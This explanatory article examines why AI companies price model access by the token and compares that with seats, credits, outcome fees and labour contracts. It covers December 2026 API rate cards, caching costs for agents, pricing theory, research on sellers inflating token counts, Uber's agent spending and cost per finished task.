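# Why AI companies charge by the token, and how that compares with selling finished software or labour

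## What a token is and the ways AI can be sold

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The companies that build the most capable models seldom hand over a copy. They run the models on their own or rented computers and charge for use, usually by the number of tokens, the units in which they count the text that goes in and comes out. Other companies buy this access and resell it in other forms, such as a monthly subscription, a feature inside a larger program, a fee for each customer query resolved, or a contract for something they call an AI employee. The model may be the same in every case, but the risks to the buyer and the seller are quite different depending on how it is sold.

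### Tokens

A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes and that the seller counts. Before a model processes a sentence, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) shows how the company's tokenizer, tiktoken, uses one of its vocabularies to split "tiktoken is great!" into six tokens: "t", "ikt", "oken", " is", " great" and "!". Each space goes with the word after it, and the exclamation mark counts as much as "great". As a rule of thumb for English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token at about four characters or three-quarters of a word, so a 300-word page is around 400 tokens.

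The number of tokens in a text depends on the vocabulary. Two older OpenAI vocabularies split "antidisestablishmentarianism" into five tokens and two newer ones split it into six, while a Japanese birthday greeting takes fourteen tokens in the older pair and eight in the newest. *Token-as-a-Utility* (Aun, Liew and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that the same text can take up to fifteen times as many tokens in one language as in another, so at the same price per token, people writing in some languages pay more.

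Sellers usually price what the model reads (input tokens) separately from what it writes (output tokens). Many models also write out reasoning before they answer. The user never sees these reasoning tokens, but OpenAI bills them as output, so even a one-line answer can be expensive.

*Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) gives the usual reason for charging by the token, which is that the computing a request needs is proportional to the number of tokens in it, so a price per token follows the seller's costs. This holds fairly well within one model but poorly between models, because the computing per token depends on how the model is built, and one model may need many more tokens than another to finish the same job. A job can therefore be expensive even when the price per token is low.

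### Training and inference

An AI company needs chips for training and inference. Training creates the model by running vast amounts of text through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions are good. Inference means running the trained model to produce an answer. Training costs the same whether a thousand people or a hundred million use the model, but inference costs money every time. The serving cost is what the seller spends to run the model for a given use.

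A company pays to train each model once, but training is a recurring cost because companies replace their models within months. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before it released GPT-5, then earned about $2 billion over its serving costs in the four months before a successor arrived. They acknowledge that research spending can't be cleanly assigned to one model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also pays for both development and serving, but in different proportions. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving tokens to customers and $9.7 billion on computing to develop future models, against revenue of $16.28 billion, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for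 billions in compute*.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after serving costs, but before research, training and staff costs. If the $2.4 billion is the whole of Anthropic's serving cost, its gross margin was about 85 percent. Sevilla and colleagues put OpenAI's at about 30 percent in late 2025, but their figure includes the cost of serving free users, which was 40 to 50 percent of OpenAI's inference spending. Without that cost, the same figures give a margin of 60 percent or more. Comparing AI companies' gross margins therefore requires checking whether each figure includes the cost of free users.

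### Why software is cheap to share and AI is not

A company that sells ordinary software spends a lot to write the program and then almost nothing to serve each additional user, which is why software companies could charge per user. An accountant who opened the program twice a month cost the seller about the same as one who worked in it all day. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (Gupta, 2026), a study of public price pages by an employee of the payments company Stripe, describes the per-user fee as a rough stand-in for value that spared the seller from metering anything. Sellers still have to pay for servers, and gross margins of 60 to 80 percent are typical for software companies.

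Each answer from an AI model takes up time on an accelerator, the expensive, specialised chip that runs the model. Heavy users can consume hundreds of times as much as light ones, so two customers on the same fee may cost the seller very different amounts. The chips also cost money when idle. *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (Zhu, 2026) compares the capacity to a perishable good, because nobody can store an unused hour of chip time and sell it the next day. On one public marketplace for AI models, the busiest hour of the day carried 2.6 times as many tokens as the quietest. A seller with just enough chips for that busiest hour would use 69 percent of them on average.

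The cost of one more request therefore depends on when it arrives. At four in the morning, when chips are idle, another request costs the seller little beyond electricity, so the economics are similar to those of software. At peak times, the same request displaces someone else's or forces the seller to buy more chips. Sellers partly account for this by charging about half price for work that can wait, such as an overnight batch of documents.

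### Five ways to sell it

The simplest way to sell AI is by the token through an API, the interface through which other companies' programs call a model. Customers use as much as they like, and the bill rises with the amount, as it does for electricity. This is called usage-based pricing. The published price per token, before discounts, is the list price. Customers pay for the tokens whether or not the answer was any good.

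A kilowatt-hour is the same from any socket, but the amount of work a token represents varies between models. The cost of serving a request also depends on how many others are running alongside it, because many requests share a chip. Aun and colleagues prove that, as a result, no meter can at once add up across requests, be unaffected by what other customers are doing, and match the true cost exactly. A seller that fixes its token price in advance gives up the exact match and bears the risk that its chips will run half empty.

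Seat pricing is a fixed monthly fee for each human user. Like a gym, an AI seller hopes to profit from members who rarely use the service, but its heaviest users can run up very large costs. Use is subsidised when it is sold below the cost of serving it, not merely below list price. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month for tokens that would cost $60 through the API. If the seller spends $15 to serve them, the subscriber gets a large discount and the seller still makes money. If the seller spends $30, the use is subsidised, and lighter users or investors have to cover the difference. Most sellers protect themselves with a cap. Of 29 AI products with public prices that Gupta classified in September 2026, 16 were flat subscriptions with a usage quota and only one was a plain unmetered seat.

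Credits are a seller's own billing unit. The seller decides how many credits each kind of use takes, and can later raise that number without changing the price of a credit. Some sellers require customers to buy credits up front, and others include a monthly allowance in a subscription.

Under outcome pricing, the buyer pays only when the seller achieves a defined result. An estate agent, for example, earns commission only if the property sells. Both sides must be able to tell whether the result happened, which severely limits the use of this pricing. Every outcome-priced product that Gupta found was for customer service, where both parties can observe, attribute and audit a resolved request.

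The last way to sell AI is a contract for labour, in which the seller offers the AI as a worker or promises the work itself. A builder who charges by the hour has no profit motive to be quick, so a sensible client keeps an eye on the site. A builder who quotes a fixed price does have that motive, but also bears the risk. Under *16.202-1 Description* in the US government's purchasing rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a firm fixed price leaves the contractor with "maximum risk" and whatever profit or loss results. A fixed-price job also differs from an outcome fee, because the builder still has to finish the kitchen, whereas an estate agent who fails to sell the house simply goes unpaid. Calling an AI product a worker does not determine which kind of contract the buyer is signing, and the seller may well be charging by usage.

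### Four questions to ask of any AI product

These arrangements differ in what the seller meters, who pays when the work fails or costs more than expected, who fits the AI into the work and checks it, and who keeps the savings when costs fall.

The bill shows which unit the seller charges for, and that unit may have little to do with how the product is advertised. Tokens are easy to count, but the buyer learns almost nothing from the count about what it got. A resolved request is much closer to what the buyer wanted, though the buyer and seller can disagree about whether a particular request was resolved.

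The risk of failure matters most with agents. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools and rereading its own work, and it can use a lot of tokens and still produce a useless result. The cost per task is the total spent to finish one task, including failed attempts. Suppose each attempt costs $3 in tokens, one attempt in three succeeds, and the buyer keeps trying until something works. A finished task then costs $9 on average. The buyer pays the extra $6 under token pricing, while the seller pays it if the buyer is charged an outcome fee.

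The cost of a failed request and the cost of extra computing can also fall on different parties. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) models a service with a fixed price per request. The user pays even when no answer comes back, and the suppliers pay for any extra computing. Under per-token pricing, more hidden reasoning brings in more revenue. In Feng and Stiller's tests of models on 106 programming problems, metered bills rose faster than the cost of running the models in every configuration for which they had prices. Under a fixed price, extra reasoning only adds to costs, so whichever supplier pays for the chips will tend to skimp on it.

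Neither tendency is always bad for the user. Leaving aside waiting time and the harm from wrong answers, extra reasoning is worthwhile when a correct answer is worth more than the added cost divided by the added chance of getting one. For example, reasoning that costs four cents and raises the chance of a correct answer by two percentage points is worthwhile only if a correct answer is worth more than $2. A metered seller will tend to do too much of this reasoning when the answer is worth less than that, and a fixed-price seller will tend to do too little when it is worth more.

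Some losses fall outside the fee. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that when an agent signs a contract or files a document with a regulator, the expected damage from a mistake (its probability times the loss it would cause) is far larger than the cost of the computing. Under an outcome fee, the buyer pays nothing if the agent produces no result. But a buyer who accepts a wrong result as correct has no protection unless the contract adds some liability. Token pricing puts the risk of a failed task on the buyer, but the seller still risks losing customers. Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future computing purchases, Kahn reported, while many of its customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

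A buyer of tokens also has to fit the AI into its own work by connecting it to company records, writing its instructions and reading what it produces. FinOps Foundation's *Managing AI Token Costs from Direct Model Provider APIs*, guidance from an industry body for people who manage technology spending, puts the supporting machinery (databases, coordinating software, monitoring) at 40 to 60 percent of the cost of many AI features. Neither that cost nor the cost of checking by staff appears on the model company's invoice. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a theoretical study of when organisations replace people with AI, counts integration, maintenance and oversight as recurring costs alongside inference. A buyer of a finished product leaves much of the fitting to the vendor. A vendor that charges by outcome often defines success too, and the buyer then has to check that definition.

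Costs can fall because chips and models improve, or because someone finds a more efficient way to do the job. A buyer of tokens keeps all the savings from using fewer tokens or a smaller model, but benefits from cheaper chips only if the seller lowers its price. Credits put the seller in a stronger position. Gupta points out that a fixed monthly allowance does not grow when the seller's costs drop, so the seller can keep the difference or pass it on, though he infers this from how credits work and did not measure what sellers do. Under an outcome fee or a fixed-price job, the seller keeps both kinds of saving until the contract comes up for renewal or a rival quotes less.

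## OpenAI's and Anthropic's API price lists: why the token is the unit

OpenAI opened its first API in June 2020. Developers sent text to GPT-3, a language model running on OpenAI's computers, got a reply, and paid by the token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), a study of token prices since then, puts the early price at $60 per million input tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic still sell their models this way, and each now charges $8 per million input tokens for its newest flagship model. Companies that sell AI in other forms usually have to buy tokens themselves, unless they run their own model.

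### The price lists in December 2026

Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models* give these rates, in dollars per million tokens:

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 8 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Cache write | 10 | 5 | 2.50 | 10 | 2.50 |
| Cached input | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Output | 40 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
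| Batch, input / output | 4 / 20 | 2 / 10 | 1 / 5 | 4 / 20 | 1 / 5 |
| Fast mode, input / output | 16 / 80 | 8 / 40 | not sold | 16 / 80 | 4 / 20 |

The two cache rows cover text that is repeated across requests, such as a long set of instructions. The seller can store its work on that text and reuse it. The buyer pays a little more than the input price to store the text (the cache write), then a small fraction of the input price whenever a later request uses it (cached input). The write prices in the table are for the shortest storage on offer, which is five minutes at Anthropic and thirty at OpenAI. Batch rates are for work that can wait, and fast mode is for urgent work. OpenAI called its fast mode "priority processing" until July 2026, and also sells an "ultrafast" version at three times the standard rate, rising to six times in March 2027.

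The two flagships cost the same on every line except cached input. Output costs exactly five times as much as input for every model in the table. These models differ greatly in size and price, so the true cost of output is unlikely to be five times that of input for each one. On OpenAI's rate card, output from GPT-5.3, an older model, costs eight times as much as input. The companies seem to have settled on five because it is a round number and roughly right.

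Some charges on the price lists aren't based on tokens. Both companies charge $10 per thousand web searches. OpenAI bills live voice conversations by the second, at five cents a minute while the model is active. Anthropic charges eight cents an hour for running an agent on the company's machines, in addition to the token charges. In its example, an hour of coding with Opus 5.5 uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens, which cost 50 cents, and the running time adds 8 cents.

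### Why the rates differ

When a chip runs a language model, its arithmetic speed limits how fast it can read the prompt, and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can fetch data from memory, limits how fast it can write the answer.

The whole prompt is available from the start, so the chip can work on all of its tokens at once and keep its arithmetic units busy. Part of the work is comparing each token with the others, so for very long prompts the work grows faster than the prompt's length.

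A model writes one token at a time because it needs each token to compute the next. For every new token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that training produced) from memory again, and it does little arithmetic with them, so its arithmetic units are idle most of the time. Writing a token therefore occupies the chip for much longer than reading one, which is why output tokens cost more than input tokens.

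Batching reduces this waiting. As the parameters arrive from memory, the chip can use them to work out the next token for many users at once, so one fetch serves the whole batch. But the chip also has to fetch its stored work on each user's context, the text the model has read and written so far, so each step gets slower as the batch grows.

Suppose that to produce one token for every user in a batch, the chips take 20 milliseconds to fetch the model's parameters, plus 1 millisecond per user. A single user gets a token every 21 milliseconds. Fifty users each wait 70 milliseconds per token, but the chips produce fifty tokens in that time, or one every 1.4 milliseconds. Each token costs a fifteenth as much, but each user's answer arrives at less than a third of the speed. A group of eight Nvidia H100 chips rents for $18.32 an hour, so a million output tokens would cost $107 to produce for one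 user at a time and $7 in a batch of fifty. The speeds are invented, but they illustrate how much the cost of a token can depend on the number of users sharing the chips.

McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, wrote this trade-off down as a formula for the time that a batch takes:

time = (ax² + bx + c) + y(d + eB + fBx)

Here x is the number of input tokens, y is the number of output tokens and B is the number of requests in the batch. The first bracket is the time spent reading the prompt, including a squared term that matters for long prompts. The second is the time per written token, where d is the fixed time needed to fetch the parameters and the terms with B are the slowdown from processing requests together. They fitted the other letters to response times for Llama 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on two generations of Nvidia chip, the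 H100 and the newer B200. The fit was very close for batches of up to 64 requests and prompts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, though agents often work with far longer prompts.

Batch and fast-mode prices follow from the same trade-off. A job that can wait can run on idle chips and be grouped with many others. A customer who wants speed has to share a chip with fewer others or use a better chip, and pays for the tokens the seller could otherwise have sold. Anthropic's fast mode generates up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second for double the price.

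After a chip reads a prompt, it holds intermediate results for every token. Caching stores these results so that, if the next request starts with the same text, the seller can load them instead of computing them again. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured the saving on a small model running on a laptop graphics card. With a prompt of 65,536 tokens, a request that started from scratch took 48 seconds, while one that reused stored results took 0.21 seconds and cost 237 times less. The exact figure does not carry over to a data centre, which has different costs and where stored results take up memory that other customers could use. Even so, cached input on Fable 5.2 costs one fortieth of the normal price, a much smaller discount than that measurement would support. The discount is growing, with cached input falling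 from a tenth of the input price on GPT-6 Astra to a twentieth on its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

The lists differ most on long prompts. OpenAI doubles GPT-6 Astra's input and cache rates once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens. Anthropic multiplies every rate for Haiku 5.5, its cheapest model, by five when a prompt passes 100,000 tokens. But a 900,000-token request to Fable 5.2 costs the same per token as a 9,000-token one, and the longer request is surely harder to serve per token. Fable 5.2 buyers with short prompts therefore probably pay part of the cost of serving long ones.

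### An agent that makes twenty calls

Caching matters most for agents, because the model keeps no memory between calls. At each step, the program running the agent resends the whole history, including the instructions, the files it has opened and the results of earlier steps.

Suppose an agent makes twenty calls. Its context starts at 20,000 tokens and grows by 5,000 with each call, so the last call sends 115,000. The twenty calls together send 1.35 million input tokens. Only 115,000 of those are new, and the other 1,235,000 are repeats. Suppose also that the agent writes 1,000 tokens on each call, 20,000 in all. At current list prices, the job costs:

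| | Either flagship, no caching | Fable 5.2, caching | GPT-6.2 Astra, caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input (115,000 tokens) | $0.92 | $1.15 | $1.15 |
| Repeated input (1,235,000 tokens) | $9.88 | $0.25 | $0.49 |
| Output (20,000 tokens) | $0.80 | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| Total | $11.60 | $2.20 | $2.44 |

Caching cuts the bill by about four-fifths. With caching on Fable 5.2, repeated text makes up 91 percent of the input tokens but only 11 percent of the bill. Most of the bill is for text that the agent reads or writes for the first time.

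Caching also slows the growth of the bill as a job gets longer. Without it, doubling the job to forty calls would more than triple the cost, to $39.20, because every added call resends a longer history. With caching on Fable 5.2, forty calls cost $4.65, slightly more than double the cost of twenty.

These savings depend on the agent keeping a steady pace. Suppose it pauses before its eleventh call so that a person can approve something, and the approval takes ten minutes. The five-minute cache has expired, so the agent must store all 70,000 tokens again, which costs 70 cents instead of the roughly 6 cents the call's input would have cost. Anthropic also sells one-hour storage at twice the input price. Using it for the whole job would add 69 cents, so it pays for itself if the agent is likely to stall more than once. Switching to another company's model halfway through has the same effect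 as a long pause, because the new seller has none of the stored tokens.

The price step on Haiku 5.5 applies here too. The same job costs only about six cents on that model, but the last three calls are over 100,000 tokens each and together cost more than the first seventeen.

A buyer can also send less history. Lu and colleagues found that compressing the irrelevant passages in legal contracts left the quality of the answers almost unchanged, as long as the passage with the answer stayed whole. But in their artificial agent transcripts, deleting any single early observation cut the success rate from 100 percent to about zero. Someone has to know which parts matter, and the buyer also pays when that person gets it wrong.

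Whether bills like this one rise or fall over time depends on how many calls agents make, which has grown quickly.

### Why sellers chose the token

The usual argument for charging by the token is that tokens track the seller's costs. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) adds that they also determine how much memory a request uses and how well it fits into a batch. But a token count alone would be a poor guide to cost, since prices on Fable 5.2 range from 20 cents per million tokens for cached input to $80 for fast output. Token pricing works because the seller sets a separate price for each class of token and adds other charges, such as the hourly fee for agents, where tokens don't capture the cost at all.

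Across models, price is an even weaker guide to cost. Du found that models which reason before answering are priced on average 31.5 times as high per token as those that don't. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model at $0.55 per million input tokens, against $15 for OpenAI's o1. Du concludes that the high prices reflected market power, since nobody could profitably sell reasoning at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive. Du assumes, without showing it, that DeepSeek was making money at that price and that the two models needed similar amounts of computing. Still, a 27-fold difference in price is hard to explain by costs alone.

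Tokens are also easy to count after the fact, which matters because nobody knows beforehand how long an answer will be. *Prediction-Assisted Pricing and Admission for LLM APIs with Stochastic Token Consumption* (2026) points out that a seller has to set its price before it knows what a request will consume, since the length of the output depends on the prompt, the model's random choices and when it stops. A seller who charged a fixed price per request would have to guess the length, or plan for the longest possible answer and waste capacity. Charging by the token spares the seller that guess and passes the uncertainty to the buyer. Buyers can estimate their input fairly well. Anthropic estimates that a research paper in PDF form is about 125,000 tokens, so having Fable 5.2 read one costs about a dollar. The output is much harder to predict.

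Based on the evidence below, I think the strongest reason for charging by the token is that the seller of a general model does not know what each use is worth.

A request to summarise ten pages looks the same to OpenAI whether the pages are a student's homework or a contract for a billion-dollar merger. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in companies that build products on AI models, advises those companies not to charge by the token, because they know what job they are doing for the customer and can price it. It makes an exception for companies that sell access to the model itself. In its survey of 50 technical buyers, 27 preferred credits tied to recognisable work and 14 preferred tokens, but they were choosing how to pay for applications, so the result is weak evidence of how buyers want to pay for APIs.

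### What economic theory recommends

In *The Economics of Large Language Models*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025) asked how a company selling access to a language model should set its prices to earn the most. In their model, a buyer has many tasks and values accuracy differently on each. More tokens make an answer more accurate, with diminishing returns. The seller knows roughly what kinds of buyers exist but not which kind it is facing.

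This looks hopeless for the seller, because a buyer's private information is a whole list of tasks and values. But they show that if returns diminish in a particular standard way, and buyers can spend their tokens on whatever they like, a single number sums up the list. For a buyer with s equally valuable tasks, each with value w, the number is

θ = w × s^(1−α−β)

where α and β measure how strongly accuracy responds to input and output tokens. If α and β add up to one half, θ is w times the square root of s. A buyer with one task of value 10 and a buyer with a hundred tasks of value 1 then both have a θ of 10. At prices equal to cost, they use the same total number of tokens and get the same benefit. The seller doesn't need to know whether it is serving a law firm with one important contract or a shop with a hundred product descriptions. The total that each buyer purchases tells it all it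 can use.

This supports selling by the token, but not the flat rate on the price lists. In the paper's model, the seller does best with a menu of two-part tariffs, each a fixed fee plus a price per token. In the 2026 revision, retitled *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, the best contract is a committed budget, which the buyer pays up front and then spends on different classes of token, each priced at what it costs to serve.

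A flat rate per token can prevent sales that would benefit both sides. Suppose a million tokens cost the seller $2 to serve and the list price is $8. A buyer with a job that needs a million tokens and is worth $5 won't run it, although the two sides could have shared a $3 gain. If the buyer had paid an upfront fee and then $2 per million tokens, the job would go ahead, and the seller could make its profit from the fee.

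The model assumes a single seller and a constant cost for each kind of token. Batching breaks the second assumption, since the cost of a token depends on how busy the chips are. Competition matters more, because a buyer who can switch to a rival tomorrow has little reason to pay a large fee today. The revision adds a group of open-source competitors and finds that they change how much each buyer uses and who buys at all. It also includes plain per-token pricing among the arrangements its theory accounts for. Actual prices are less flat than they look. Anthropic says that discounts may be available for high-volume customers, and monthly plans with a usage quota resemble a committed budget.

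McDougall and Sankaralingam reach a result closer to the price lists. Their buyers also care about speed, and differ in what they will pay, how many tasks they have and how much they mind waiting. In their model, a thousand tasks cost the seller a thousand times as much as one, so the best price per task is the same for large and small customers, and there is no volume discount. They present this as a theoretical basis for flat per-token prices. The result depends heavily on the cost assumption. They say that a batch can contain only one buyer's tasks, which would make small customers more expensive to serve, but they ignore this limit when calculating costs. Real sellers mix many customers' requests in one batch, so flat pricing is probably better justified than their argument shows.

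They also estimated what a seller gains by offering two speeds on different chips instead of one. In their main calculation, profit rose 26 percent when buyers would tolerate a wait of up to 30 seconds, and 66 percent at 100 seconds. The figures come from a simulation with a single seller, the two generations of chip, and requests worth not much more than the cost of the hardware. When the limit was 10 seconds, offering two tiers earned 20 percent less than using the cheaper chip alone. When requests were worth ten times as much, two tiers earned less than one at most time limits, because the faster chip was the better choice for everybody. A seller would therefore have to know its customers fairly well to tell whether a second tier would raise its profit.

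### Who checks the count

The main objection to charging by the token is that the seller does the counting. A buyer sees the text of the answer but has to rely on the seller's count of the tokens in it. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) studies how a dishonest seller could exploit this.

The same text can often be split into tokens in more than one way. If a model answers "Damascus" with the two tokens "Dam" and "ascus", the seller can claim that it wrote "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge for four. The buyer sees the same word either way, so can't tell how many tokens the model produced. Running the standard tokenizer on the answer can't prove an overcharge, because models sometimes produce an unusual split.

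Competition can increase the temptation to overreport tokens. A seller who advertises a price per token 20 percent below a rival's, but reports 25 percent more tokens, earns as much per answer as the rival and attracts customers who compare price lists.

Artola Velasco and colleagues then considered a stricter rule, under which the seller must publish the probability the model gave to each token. Most services never let a model pick very unlikely tokens, so a buyer could challenge any split that the model would not have produced. They proved that finding the longest split that survives this check is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. But a dishonest seller doesn't need the longest split. Using a simple method from the paper, the seller can split a few tokens, check once whether the result is plausible, and report the honest count if it isn't.

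They tested it on answers to 600 prompts from a public chatbot site, using small open models from three families. For one Llama model, the overcharge was 11.2 percent when the service excluded only the least likely 1 percent of choices, 1.8 percent when it excluded 5 percent, and 0.28 percent when it excluded 10 percent. Most of the extra revenue was profit, since the check costs little to run. The method worked only with the model's randomness set high, as people do for creative writing. Under the stricter rule, the overcharge is therefore large only when randomness is high and few choices are excluded, while without the rule it has no technical limit.

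The study shows that overcharging is possible but gives no evidence that any company does it. A large seller would be breaking its contracts and risking its reputation for a gain of a few percent. Artola Velasco and colleagues reply that companies in other industries have taken that risk when buyers couldn't check, and that many smaller firms with less reputation to lose now sell access to models.

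Their remedy is to charge by the character. They prove that if the price of an answer is the sum of the prices of its parts, only a price that depends on the characters alone removes the seller's incentive to misreport. The seller can keep its average margin by multiplying its token price by the average number of tokens per character. At $40 per million output tokens and four characters to a token, that comes to $10 per million characters.

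The price would then follow costs less closely, because the amount of computing still depends on the number of tokens. In their tests, a seller with a 20 percent margin under token pricing would lose money on 8 percent of answers after the switch, mainly those in languages other than English, whose text splits into more tokens per character. A seller might respond by serving those languages less well, or by charging more for them, as token pricing already does.

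If AI companies charged by the character, buyers still couldn't check the whole bill, because they can count only the characters they see and OpenAI bills for reasoning it doesn't show them. A seller could still earn more by making its model wordier. With token pricing, the seller also controls the unit. A new tokenizer, such as the one Anthropic introduced with Opus 4.7, can change the number of tokens in the same page while the price per token stays the same.

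Sellers can also lengthen answers without being dishonest, because they choose the default amount of reasoning. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026) models a seller that sets both a token price and a default, and a user who can accept the default, change it or leave. Suppose a correct answer is worth $1 to the user, and r tokens of reasoning raise the chance of one by 0.3 × (1 − e^(−r/2000)). At $40 per million tokens, and ignoring waiting time, the user does best with about 2,640 tokens. If the default is 4,000, the extra tokens cost 5.4 cents and add 3.9 cents of value. The user is 1.5 cents worse off, but will accept the default if changing it is more trouble than that.

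In their model, the default doesn't affect users who don't mind changing it, who end up with the amount that suits them best. That assumes users know how much reasoning helps with their task. GPT-6 Astra offers five levels of effort, from low to max. A developer who sends the same kind of request thousands of times can test them all and find the cheapest one that works, but someone who sends a request once can't know whether a lower setting would have been enough.

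## Uber's AI budget: why bills rise while token prices fall

In April 2026, Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information that the company had already spent its AI budget for the year and that he was "back to the drawing board". The cause was surging use of coding agents, particularly Anthropic's Claude Code, which can read a company's code, change it and run the tests. Uber had encouraged employees to use these tools as much as possible, and ranked its software engineers on leaderboards by how much they used them.

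Mills (2026), in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*, says Uber's AI budget ran out in the first quarter, while the programmer Simon Willison (2026) says it lasted four months. Willison wasn't surprised, because Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become. If he is right, Uber overspent mainly because its forecast was wrong, and the overspending doesn't show whether the money was well spent.

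Uber published its own figures in August, in Medisetty's *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (2026). Between February and August, the number of employees using AI agents each week grew 7-fold and their weekly requests grew 9.4-fold. Total spending rose over the period but had been roughly stable since April. Medisetty used a single model for a fair comparison of costs, and its cost per thousand requests fell 34 percent from its peak.

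That fall alone can't explain the stable bill. If all the growth in requests had come after April, a 34 percent saving would still have left the bill about six times as high. Either much of the growth came earlier, or Uber moved a lot of work to cheaper models, which a comparison within one model leaves out. Medisetty gives no dollar total, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

### Why cheaper tokens don't mean a smaller bill

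Medisetty splits Uber's spending into six terms:

total spend = users × sessions per user × turns per session × requests per turn × tokens per request × price per token

A turn is one instruction to the agent, and it can lead to many requests, which are calls to the model. The seller sets only the last term, the token price. If that price halves while each of the other five terms rises by 50%, the bill almost quadruples.

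Token prices have fallen. Epoch AI used six benchmarks over three years to measure how quickly the price of a fixed level of ability dropped. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, and the rate for other milestones ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The fastest falls were the most recent, so Epoch AI was unsure that they would last. In March 2026, Du measured the price of a token within each tier of the market, which fell more slowly. It halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models, or about 47 and 36 percent a year.

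Buyers get the full benefit of falling token prices only if they are content with models as capable as last year's, and most want the better model. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 cost $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens. Buyers who have since moved to GPT-6.2 Astra pay $8 and $40, while those who chose GPT-6.2 Sol pay $2 and $10, about the same as before.

Token use has also grown faster than prices have fallen. *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a brief by the consultancy Bain, which found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while token use grew by 450 percent. At half the price and 5.5 times the use, the bill is 2.75 times as large.

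Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that coal consumption had soared even though the Watt steam engine used coal more efficiently. Halving a price raises spending only if use more than doubles. At companies like Uber, spending probably rose mainly because engineers used agents more as the agents became more useful, rather than because tokens became cheaper. InternetUA's *Мільйони доларів за токени* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by TechCrunch, dates the jump in spending to the release of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which came with much better tools for developers.

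### How many tokens an agent uses

Resending the whole history with every call increases an agent's token count. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the increase by running eight models as coding agents on 500 real software issues from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of programming problems, and repeating each run four times. On average, an agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, and 3,500 times as many as a single-round reasoning problem.

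The gap in cost is smaller because most of an agent's tokens are repeated text, which the seller bills at the discounted cached rate. Even so, cached text was the largest cost in every phase of the work for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model Bai and colleagues examined most closely. Its share of the cost would be lower today because the discount has grown.

The same agent can also use very different numbers of tokens on the same problem. In the most extreme case, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another, though on average the most expensive of the four runs cost only about twice as much as the cheapest. A later study, *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), found a spread of 1.34 times when it reran identical instructions, and writing the instructions differently did not change the spread. These differences mostly average out for a company that runs thousands of tasks a day, but someone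 with a single large task can't count on that.

The cost is also hard to predict. Among the problems that human experts thought would take under 15 minutes, 6.7 percent used more tokens than the average problem they expected to take over an hour. Bai and colleagues also had the agents predict their own token use. The predictions were consistently too low, and their correlation with actual use never exceeded 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

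When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each problem by cost, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files.

### Cost per task

Since an agent can fail after using millions of tokens, a buyer who wants to compare models needs to count the failures:

cost per task = cost of one attempt ÷ success rate

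If each attempt has the same chance of success, p, then it takes 1/p attempts on average to get one that works. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) traces a similar measure, "cost-of-pass", to a paper from 2025. Here is how it can reverse a comparison, with invented figures:

| | Cheaper model | Dearer model |
|---|---|---|
| Average price per million tokens | $1 | $3 |
| Tokens per attempt | 4 million | 2 million |
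| Cost per attempt | $4 | $6 |
| Success rate | 40% | 80% |
| Cost per task | $10 | $7.50 |

The model with a third of the token price costs a third more per finished task. It would have to succeed 53 percent of the time to match the other model's cost. Checking the work widens the gap. If checking each attempt takes $10 of an engineer's time, a finished task costs $35 with the model with cheaper tokens and $20 with the other.

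The formula is less reliable for any one difficult task, because a second attempt may be no more likely to succeed than the first. All eight models in the Bai study failed on the same 100 of the 500 problems, and retrying such problems only adds to the bill. Failures also tend to cost more than successes. Kimi K2, an open Chinese model, used about 2 million more tokens on those 100 problems than on the 230 that every model solved, while for GPT-5 the difference was under half a million. A buyer who estimates the cost of an attempt from successful runs alone will therefore underestimate it, by more for some models than for others.

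### When the lower list price brings the higher bill

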